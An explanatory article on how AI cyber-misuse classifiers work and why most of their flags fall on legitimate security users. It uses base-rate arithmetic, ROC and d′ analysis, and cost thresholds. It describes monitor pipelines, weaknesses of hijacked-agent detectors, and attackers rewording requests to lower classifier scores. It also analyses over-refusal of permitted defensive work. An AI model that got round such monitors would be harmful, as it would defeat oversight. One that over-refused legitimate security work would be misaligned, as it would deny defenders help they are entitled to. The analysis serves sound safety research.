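# Base rates and false refusals in AI filters for cyber misuse

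## What cyber misuse classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A cyber misuse classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's outputs, for likely help with a cyberattack, and can trigger a block. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such classifiers alongside their strongest models, which can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Criminals and spies want this ability to break into systems, and security staff want it to fix the flaws first. A classifier can therefore err by missing an attacker or by stopping a defender. The second error is called a false refusal, which is a legitimate request that the system refuses, blocks or sends to a weaker model.

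### From request to decision

Many current models work as agents that open files, run commands and read the results, and the classifier reads this text as well as the user's questions. The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, covers the user's prompts, the model's outputs and its tool calls (the commands and programs it runs), according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the content to a category in a taxonomy of cyber threats, and the category determines whether the user may see the response. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, OpenAI added a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it composes an answer. When this classifier detects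 a suspicious pattern, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The amount of text a classifier scores can make a large difference to what it blocks. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology newsletter O'Reilly Radar, had stored instructions that made Claude read and summarise about a dozen technology news sites every day. After a couple of months, Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards began to block them, apparently because the description of one site contained a phrase about vulnerabilities and exploits. Loukides rewrote the phrase, but the old session kept returning the same error whatever the prompt, while a new session ran the corrected instructions without trouble. The explanation came from Claude itself, so it is only a plausible guess, although the new session's success fits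 the idea that the classifier scores the whole conversation.

A classifier typically computes a score from its input, and its operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. A reasoning model that returns a category has no single threshold to adjust, but the line between categories in its written policy serves the same purpose. OpenAI set the threshold of its first tier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity-related content. Anthropic chooses to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests the safety margin, and explains that the company made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch in order to miss fewer harmful requests.

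After a flag, the system can block the answer before the first word, cut it off partway, or hand the request to a less capable model, a step known as fallback. Developers who use Anthropic's models receive a response marked as a refusal, with a label such as "cyber" for the policy area, and they can arrange for another Claude model to answer instead. Once a conversation has fallen back, later turns may go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Flags can also count against an account. At OpenAI, a flagged coding session triggers further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review, after which the company may warn the user, restrict access or ban the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

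### Trained refusals and separate classifiers

A model can also decline a request with no classifier involved, because developers train models to refuse certain kinds of help. The classifier is a separate system, which its operator can adjust or switch off without changing the model. The two kinds of refusal can look much the same to a user. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that both return the same "refusal" code, and that only an accompanying category shows which classifier, if any, was responsible.

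*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a comparison that separates the layers. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests such as building exploit chains, bypassing authentication and escalating privileges.

| Model and access | Separate safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, access for approved defenders | Removed | 2.0% |
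| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | Special access | 95.0% |

Removing the separate safeguards changed the result by half a percentage point, and almost all of the difference came from training. OpenAI built this test from the kind of request that its general models already decline, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers have no effect. On milder work, the classifiers may well cause most of the refusals. OpenAI states that its system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and that removing them helps defenders.

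Many published figures cover only one layer, either the model or the classifiers around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) that OpenAI ran on the model alone, without the classifiers used in production. Counts of classifier blocks, on the other hand, leave out requests that the model itself refused. Security professionals encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks. Anthropic warns vetted users of its *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives them looser safeguards, to expect some of each even on work that the programme permits.

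### One question from two people

Suppose an analyst deletes a malicious program from a colleague's laptop, but it returns when the machine restarts. The analyst pastes the code into an AI model and asks how it survives a reboot. The answer might be a scheduled task or an altered startup setting, and with it the analyst can clean the machine and check others for the same trace. An intruder who wants to keep access to a hacked laptop after a restart can paste the same code, ask the same question and use the same answer. Security people call this kind of knowledge dual use because it serves both defence and attack.

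Written policies do not resolve this difficulty. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classifies cyber requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. It lists persistence, meaning surviving a reboot, under high-risk dual use, and malware reverse engineering and incident response under benign, so the analyst's question fits both categories. Anthropic says context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one, meaning "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but neither fact is in the code or the question. The companies also classify requests somewhat differently, since OpenAI listed malware reverse engineering among the uses its February programme of identity checks was meant for.

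### Counting the errors

Every case that reaches a classifier lands in one of four cells.

| | Classifier flags the case | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious case** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed attack |
| **Legitimate case** | False positive (FP), a false refusal if a block or fallback follows | True negative (TN) |

Four quantities come out of the table, and people confuse them often enough that the definitions are worth having in full:

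- The **true positive rate** is the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). Engineers also call it recall or the detection rate.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of legitimate cases that the classifier flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, TP / (TP + FP).
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are malicious before any test, (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).

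A "case" may be a single request, a session or an account, and the error rates depend on which is counted. If an analyst sends 200 harmless requests in a one-day session and the classifier blocks one, the false positive rate by request is 0.5%, but the whole session counts as a false positive.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex show how much hangs on the distinctions. On a test set of prompts, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%; on a set of model responses it had 88.8% and 24.1%. A precision of 37.1% means about 1.7 wrong flags for every right one. It does not give the false positive rate, because that depends on how many harmful prompts the set contained:

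false positive rate = true positive rate × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

The two published numbers imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless prompts if one prompt in ten was harmful, but about 1.3% if one in a hundred was. OpenAI deliberately filled the set with borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version to make it hard, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. Conversely, a classifier with fixed error rates loses precision as attackers become rarer, as Stefan Axelsson showed for intrusion detection.

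The published precision also depends on how OpenAI's experts labelled the content. They treated high-risk dual use as something the monitor should flag, so a licensed tester who asks for a working exploit counts as a correct detection. By the definitions above, the tester's request is legitimate and blocking it is a false refusal. If such testers are among those flagged, precision measured against people's actual purposes would be lower than the published figure.

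### Moving the threshold and improving the separation

Signal detection theory provides a way to describe a classifier independently of any one threshold. The scores of legitimate cases can be drawn as a bell curve, and the scores of malicious cases as a second bell curve further to the right that overlaps the first. The threshold is a vertical line, and the system flags everything to its right. Moving the line left catches more attackers but also flags more defenders, and moving it right has the opposite effect.

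The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every position of the threshold. It runs from the corner where the system flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them, and a better classifier's curve bows towards the upper left corner, where a perfect classifier would sit, catching every attacker and stopping no defender. Overlap between the two groups makes perfect classification impossible, and the size of the overlap differs from one task to another. Loukides uses the ROC curve to argue that perfect guardrails are impossible, but the curve alone does not rule them out.

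If both bell curves are normal distributions with the same spread, a single number describes the separation, namely the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. If the legitimate scores are centred on 0, the malicious scores on d′, and the threshold is at t, the false positive rate is the area of the legitimate curve beyond t, so z(false positive rate) = −t. The malicious curve is d′ further right, so z(true positive rate) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′, which does not depend on the threshold.

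For a classifier that catches 95% of malicious cases, z(0.95) is 1.64. At a false positive rate of 10%, z is −1.28, so the required d′ is about 2.9. The required d′ rises to about 4.0 at a false positive rate of 1% and about 4.7 at 0.1%. The last column below shows the alternative, where the operator moves the threshold without changing the classifier.

| False positive rate | d′ needed to catch 95% | Share caught if d′ stays at 2.93 |
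|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.93 | 95% |
| 1% | 3.97 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 4.74 | 43% |

A classifier with d′ = 2.93 that is set to stop only one defender in a thousand will miss more than half of the attackers. To catch 99% of attackers instead of 95%, the same classifier has to flag about 27% of legitimate cases. These figures assume that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, and that assumption is weakest in the tails, where a rate of 0.1% falls. Attackers also rewrite their requests to look innocent, which lowers their scores and reduces d′ even if the classifier stays the same.

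Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin by moving the classifier's threshold. When it revised the model's biology safeguards in August 2026, it both moved the threshold and improved the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and permitted content, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic reports that the classifier became better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, and that its boundary moved to let more through. The fall in fallbacks doesn't show how much each change contributed, because separating them would require the detection rates before and after the revision.

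This kind of retraining works when the two groups' requests differ in a way the old classifier did not detect, as a question about a routine blood test differs from one about making a toxin more potent. The analyst and the intruder who ask the reboot question are harder to separate. A content-only classifier receives the text, code and files of the exchange but no verified facts about the user and no history, so it must give identical exchanges identical scores. No threshold can then allow one and block the other, and more training on the same text won't help. Statisticians call the remaining error irreducible. To raise d′ for such a pair, the operator has to give the classifier information that differs between them.

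## Why rare misuse makes most alarms false

Testers measure a classifier's error rates on cases they already know to be misuse or legitimate. An operator who receives a flag has to infer whether the case is misuse, which requires both the error rates and the base rate. When attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier will raise most of its flags on legitimate users, because there are so many more of them.

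### Bayes' rule and precision

Suppose that a share b of all cases is malicious. Write TPR for the classifier's true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The classifier then correctly flags b × TPR of all cases and wrongly flags (1 − b) × FPR of them. Precision is therefore:

precision = (b × TPR) / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

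odds that a flagged case is malicious = [b / (1 − b)] × [TPR / FPR]

The left-hand bracket holds the odds before the test. The other bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attacker is to be flagged than a legitimate user. If the starting odds are tiny, they can still be small after being multiplied by a large likelihood ratio.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the effect with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99, from 1:9,999 to about 1:101, so a patient who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common the disease is (its base rate) when interpreting the result.

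### Axelsson's two intrusions a day

An intrusion detection system watches a network's traffic or a computer's logs and raises an alarm when something resembles a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, that produces about 1,000,000 audit records (entries in a security log) a day. He assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day and used two in the calculation. He estimated that an intrusion touches ten records on average, based on an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave in logs. The base rate is then 2 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000 records.

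Now let the detector catch every intrusion, and let it raise a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000:

precision = (0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

One alarm in three is still false. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision drops to 58%. To count alarms per day, he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, which leaves the base rate unchanged.

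| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it catches 100% | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Going from 70% detection to perfect detection raises precision by at most nine percentage points, while a tenfold rise in the false positive rate cuts it from 67% to 17%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on suppressing false alarms, and much less on recognising attacks. The absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also be right 99.998% of the time, because that share of events is harmless.

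The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Nobody had yet run experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these to mean that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarm at that rate.

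In 1999, Stefan Axelsson doubted that any detector could catch even half of all intrusions at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He checked this against published test results in a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His standard was 70% detection with one false alarm per 100,000 events, and where a study gave a range, he used the value most favourable to the detector. Several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, which he estimated would leave from 15% down to 0.15% of alarms genuine. These included all the anomaly detectors, which flag any departure from normal behaviour.

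A few systems came close to meeting the standard. One performed best in an evaluation of detectors that look for known attack patterns, which Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson was wary of this result because detection fell sharply when the attacks were new, and he suspected that the false alarm rates looked good only because the harmless traffic had varied so little between training and testing. He left open whether such systems would perform as well in real use.

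### The same arithmetic in AI traffic

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million sessions. Of these, 100,000 concern security, and 100 of the security sessions are malicious. A filter flags 95% of the malicious sessions, 10% of the legitimate security sessions and 0.01% of everything else. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of a real company's traffic. This reference traffic model gives the following counts.

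| Kind of session | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Legitimate, about security | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Legitimate, about anything else | 9,900,000 | 990 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 11,075 |

If the filter blocks every session it flags, it makes 95 correct blocks and 10,980 false refusals. Its precision is 95 / 11,075, or 0.86%, so it stops about 116 legitimate sessions for every malicious one. The overall false positive rate is only 0.11%, so the company could truthfully report that its filter interrupts about one legitimate session in 900, even though it refuses one in ten legitimate security sessions.

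The number of malicious sessions is the least reliable assumption, because nobody can count attackers who go unnoticed. The next table varies this number and holds the filter's error rates fixed.

| Malicious sessions among the 100,000 about security | Precision | Legitimate security sessions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.86% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 10% |

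Even if one security session in ten were malicious, about half of the flags would be wrong. The last column stays the same because the false positive rate does not depend on the base rate. That column shows defenders how often the filter will interfere with their work. Precision matters more to a company deciding whether a flag justifies banning an account.

Researchers who test AI monitors have begun to correct for the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, uses an estimate that roughly 8% of real queries are malicious in some way. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of 44%. At the 0.1% base rate of the security sessions above, its precision would be 0.9%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that precision also fell sharply when GPT-4.1 searched for hidden intentions in language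 models and only 5% of the cases contained any.

Measured results for AI agents are worse than these round-number examples. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested several detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an agent. One had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With attacks in 2% of runs, its precision was 7.6%, and at 0.1% the formula gives 0.4%. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is very low for a detector with that large an area under the curve. A neural network with an area of 0.936 reached 23.8% precision at the 2% base rate, but it caught only 68% of the attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

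### Where the false alarms fall

Security sessions are 1% of the traffic in the reference model but receive 91% of the false refusals. A second filter could also catch 95% of attackers and have the same overall false positive rate of 0.11%, but spread its errors evenly over all legitimate sessions. It would refuse about 110 legitimate security sessions instead of 9,990, and its precision would still be 0.86%. The usual summary figures would be the same for both filters. A company that publishes only those figures leaves out the false positive rate for security work, which is what its security customers most need to know.

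Errors are unlikely to spread evenly, because a cyber classifier looks for the same things that defenders handle. In the tests on hijacked agents, three of the detectors flagged "hard negatives" more often than ordinary benign runs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* concludes that the mix of harmless cases affects precision as much as the rarity of attacks does. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that language models raised most of their false positives in categories with recognisable syntax. A script that downloads a safe program contains a network command, and the models often labelled it a dropper (a program that fetches malware).

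Older detectors make the same kind of mistake. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms. One of them had a customer that sells furniture called drop tables. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database, and attackers try to get websites to run it, so every sale set off a database attack alarm. The team could not turn the alarm off without missing real attacks.

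The relevant base rate for a cyber filter is the share of security-related sessions that are malicious. In the reference model, this is 0.1%, a hundred times the share in all traffic. The millions of sessions about recipes and essays almost never come near the threshold, so adding ten million more would lower the overall false positive rate but change nothing for a defender. OpenAI's two-stage monitor explicitly separates security traffic from the rest by sending only cybersecurity content to its second stage.

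### Requests, sessions and accounts

The same filter can look harmless or intolerable depending on whether one counts requests, sessions or defenders. Suppose that each legitimate security session contains 20 requests and that the filter wrongly refuses 0.53% of them, with independent errors. The filter will then stop 10% of sessions. If each defender opens 20 sessions a month, 88% of defenders will be refused at least once that month.

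The assumption that errors are independent across sessions is doubtful. A malware analyst who pastes similar code every day will probably get similar scores every day. In the extreme case, the filter would refuse every session from one defender in ten and no sessions from the rest. The rate per session would still be 10%, but a minority would be unable to use the model for their work at all, whereas with independent errors nearly everyone would have an occasional nuisance. Repeated errors within a session can also inflate a count of refused requests. Loukides's blocked session, for instance, counts as one refused session but many refused requests.

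Precision also depends on whether the operator counts sessions or accounts, and on how attackers spread their sessions across accounts. The 100 malicious sessions could come from five people who each run 20 sessions on one account, or from one person who opens 100 throwaway accounts. If the operator flags every account with at least one flagged session, about 4,390 of the 4,995 legitimate accounts would be flagged, leaving aside traffic unrelated to security. With five attackers, the operator would almost certainly flag all five, at a precision of 0.1%. With 100 throwaway accounts, it would flag 95, at a precision of 2%. The operator can improve precision by requiring several flags before it acts, provided that the attacker stays on one account long enough to collect them.

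Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and admitted that he had avoided it by fixing the unit at ten audit records. He thought that different kinds of intrusion would need different units. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* lists this problem and the base-rate fallacy as two key obstacles to measuring how well intrusion detection systems work.

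### What later research made of the result

Low precision does not by itself make an alarm worthless. Gaffney and Ulvila worked this out in 2001 with decision theory, and Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended the method to combinations of detectors. Let C be the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion, divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding to alarms is then worthwhile if

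C × b × TPR > (1 − b) × FPR

Answering every alarm is worthwhile only if C, the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, exceeds the number of false alarms per true one. The DARPA test data contained 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, a base rate of about 6.5 in 100,000. Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that C was 500. Under that assumption, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 15 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, about three quarters of its alarms are false, but answering all of them still has the lowest expected cost.

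With the same cost ratio, the analysis implies that it would be best to ignore all alarms if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million were intrusions, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% were. In the reference traffic model, the filter as a whole is worth running if letting a malicious session through is more than about 116 times as harmful as a false refusal. People who favour broad blocking generally think the harm is far greater than that.

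An ordinary ROC curve does not include the base rate, so it is hard to tell from one whether a false positive rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%. At Axelsson's site, the lower rate would mean roughly five times the precision. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) instead plots the true positive rate against precision, with a separate curve for each base rate. *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets* (Cardenas and Baras, 2006) named these plots B-ROC curves, with the B standing for Bayesian.

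On security sessions, the filter in the reference model has the same error rates as the classifier with d′ = 2.93 discussed earlier. Adding precision to that classifier's three thresholds gives these points on a B-ROC curve:

| Malicious sessions caught | Legitimate security sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 73% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 43% | 0.1% | 30% |

At the strictest of these settings, seven in ten flags are still wrong. To keep catching 95% of misuse and have about half of the flags correct, the operator would need a classifier with a d′ of about 4.7. Maximising precision alone would be a mistake because, as Cárdenas and colleagues point out, precision is highest when there are no false alarms, even if the detector catches almost nothing.

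Cárdenas and colleagues also questioned whether the numbers in the formula stay the same once an attacker knows about the detector. Attackers can change the base rate by attacking more or less often. They can lower the true positive rate with new or disguised attacks and raise the false positive rate by sending harmless traffic that sets off alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore proposed comparing detectors by their expected cost under the worst attack within stated bounds. A filter that does well on last year's requests may do worse against people who have studied its refusals.

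In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked so well for recommending products but was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. Part of their answer was that errors matter more in intrusion detection. A shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book, but an analyst has to spend time on every false alarm. They also stressed that unusual activity is often harmless, so a system that has learned to recognize normal activity cannot necessarily recognize attacks.

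Axelsson had guessed at how people react to false alarms, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this. Volunteers recruited at a university played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss login alarms. Half of one group's alarms were false, compared with 86% of the other's. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median precision of its decisions was 33%, compared with 80% for the other group. Both groups escalated about the same share of the true alarms, so there was no sign that people had stopped paying attention.

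Bayes' rule again explains much of the fall in precision. A volunteer who performed at the median level in the balanced group would, with the same skill, have reached only about 39% precision on the other group's alarms. The extra time is harder to explain this way. The experiment lasted an hour at most, which gave volunteers little time to tire of alarms. The paper mentions earlier work in which people did miss more attacks when 99% of alarms were false, which is roughly the rate for the filter in the reference model.

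The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois collected over four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were related to successful attacks, and at least another 27% came from failed attacks. Precision is therefore at least 27% if alarms about failed attacks count as correct, and about 0.01% if they don't. The network alerts also could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the percentages may not carry over to a company.

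About 49% of the alerts were what security staff call benign triggers, alarms that fire as their rules specify but on activity that has a legitimate business reason. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alarms were false positives, and their interviews suggest that most of these were benign triggers, not malfunctions. One interviewee explained that such activity "manifests in the same way as particular malware would". The equivalent for an AI filter is a licensed tester's request for a working exploit.

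### How far the analogy holds

Axelsson's argument depends on a person having to read the alarms, but a filter that blocks automatically can issue 10,980 false refusals without anyone at the company reading them. The users lose time or take their work elsewhere. An AI company is therefore under less pressure to tune a noisy filter than a security team is to tune a noisy detector, because the company notices false refusals mainly through complaints and lost business. Security teams are reluctant to let a detector act alone. When thieves broke into the retailer Target in 2013, its malware detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but staff had disabled that function. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security teams avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because they have seen too many false alarms.

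Reviewers' time becomes the limit again once people review the flags, as they do at OpenAI in some high-risk cases. At ten minutes each, the 11,075 flags in the reference model would take about 1,850 hours to review, or nearly a year of one person's work, to find 95 malicious sessions. At a precision of 0.86%, a company can block flagged sessions far more easily than it can investigate them. Bans would also be hard to justify, since about 99 of every 100 banned users would be innocent.

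Unlike a block, an investigation shows whether the alarm was right. Yang and colleagues could calculate their percentages because the security team had written forensic reports on the successful attacks. When an AI filter refuses a request, the user often leaves or rephrases it, and the company may never learn how the user meant to use the answer. The company can count the sessions it flags, but it has to estimate the filter's precision and the base rate of misuse.

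Blocks also differ from alarms because a refused user can reword the request and try again at once, whereas an intruder usually doesn't know that an alarm has gone off. If every attempt had an independent chance of passing, a defender facing a 10% refusal rate would be refused twice in a row only 1% of the time, and an attacker facing a 95% detection rate would have a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Rates measured on single attempts would then overstate how often the filter stops anyone for good. But attempts are not independent, since a reworded question about the same malware may well get a similar score. Retrying helps most when a stray phrase caused the refusal, and much less when the work itself resembles an attack, as it usually does for penetration testers and malware analysts.

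## The view that filters should block widely on content

Low precision makes it hard to justify banning or investigating everyone a filter flags, but blocking them may still be justified, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. People who favour wide blocking accept that nearly all the users a filter refuses are honest. They argue that a refused defender loses a little time, whereas one attacker using a strong model might shut down a hospital, so a filter should block requests even when misuse is unlikely.

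### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a session is malicious, given everything the filter can see. Write C_FP for the cost of a false refusal and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Blocking does harm only if the user is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing the session does harm only if the user is an attacker, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

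p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a malicious session and refusing a legitimate one do equal harm, the operator should block only sessions that are more likely malicious than not. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, the operator should block any session with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. At 9,999 times as much harm, that threshold falls to 0.01%.

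In the reference traffic model, blocking does less harm on average than allowing if a miss is more than about 116 times as harmful as a false refusal, which isn't a demanding condition. If a false refusal wastes $20 of a defender's time, the filter is worth having as long as the average malicious session it stops would have done more than about $2,300 of damage.

The rule applies to each session separately, however, and some flagged sessions score far above the filter's threshold while others barely cross it. In the bell-curve model with d′ = 2.93, the odds that a borderline session is malicious are the starting odds (1:999 among security sessions) multiplied by the ratio of the malicious curve's height to the legitimate curve's height at the threshold. When the filter flags 10% of legitimate security sessions, this ratio is only 0.59. A session right at the threshold is then less likely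 to be malicious than a security session picked at random, and blocking it is justified only if a miss is about 1,700 times as harmful as a false refusal.

| Legitimate security sessions flagged | Malicious sessions caught | Cost ratio above which the filter pays on average | Cost ratio above which a borderline session is worth blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 105 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 73% | 14 | 80 |
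| 0.1% | 43% | 2.3 | 8.5 |

The table covers security sessions only. False refusals in other traffic raise the first average from 105 to 116.

Suppose that a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false refusal. The 10% setting is then better than no filter, since it prevents harm equal to 19,000 false refusals while causing 9,990. But the 1% setting prevents harm equal to about 14,500 false refusals while causing only 999, so its net benefit is about 4,500 false refusals greater. Widening the filter from 1% to 10% stops about 22 more malicious sessions and refuses about 9,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 400 for each extra malicious session stopped. Showing that a filter does more good than harm overall therefore doesn't justify its width. A defender of wide blocking has to argue that even the least suspicious requests it stops are worth stopping.

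### What the two errors cost

The argument for a very high cost ratio begins with the worst attacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. C_FN is an average, so a few disasters can make it high even if most malicious sessions cause no harm. Anthropic says it accepted many false positives from its biology filter because misuse could be catastrophic.

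Uncertainty about what a model can do is also a reason for caution. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model was the company's first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. It therefore deployed the model with the safeguards for that level. This precaution makes sense in terms of expected harm, since a one-in-ten chance that a model can do great harm still adds a tenth of that harm to C_FN.

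Wide blocking may also be necessary to release a model at all. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's false positives would frustrate users, and accepted them to make the model's other capabilities widely available. If the realistic alternative was to keep the model from the public, defenders whose requests were refused lost nothing they would otherwise have had, and everyone else got a better model. This is a good argument for releasing a model with a wide filter, but a weaker one for keeping the filter wide afterwards, when the company could narrow it without withdrawing the model.

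Fallback reduces the harm of a false refusal, because the defender still gets an answer from a weaker model. It also reduces the harm attributable to a miss, because an attacker whom the filter stops still gets whatever the weaker model will provide. C_FN should therefore include only the harm that the stronger model adds.

Critics can reply that a false refusal sometimes does far more harm than a delay, because a defender who can't get help may leave a flaw unfixed and an attacker may later use it. Suppose that one false refusal in 1,000 leads to a breach as harmful as the average miss. A miss is then at most 1,000 times as harmful as the average false refusal, however terrible breaches are, because a worse breach makes both more harmful. At that ratio, the 10% setting in the table blocks too widely, since its borderline sessions are worth blocking only if the ratio is above 1,700. The dispute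 then depends on how often refusals leave systems exposed, which can't be settled by pointing to the scale of a possible catastrophe.

There is also a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

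### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories and published detailed examples for them.

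| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escalating privileges, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
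| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response | Allow, apart from errors |

The categories roughly follow the cost rule because they depend on how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Hardly any defender needs ransomware, so blocking a request for it does little harm, while failing to block one could do a great deal. The match is imperfect, since Anthropic prohibits some techniques, such as evading detection, that it acknowledges defenders use regularly. It prohibits them because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

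Vulnerability finding was the hardest activity to place. Defenders need it to fix their software, but an attacker can turn a newly found flaw into an exploit. For Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. This follows the cost rule, since failing to block a request does little harm if the attacker could have found the same flaw with another tool. But the line is difficult for a classifier to apply, because the request "find the bugs in this code" reads the same whether the bugs are obvious or would take a top expert weeks to discover, and nobody knows which until someone finds them.

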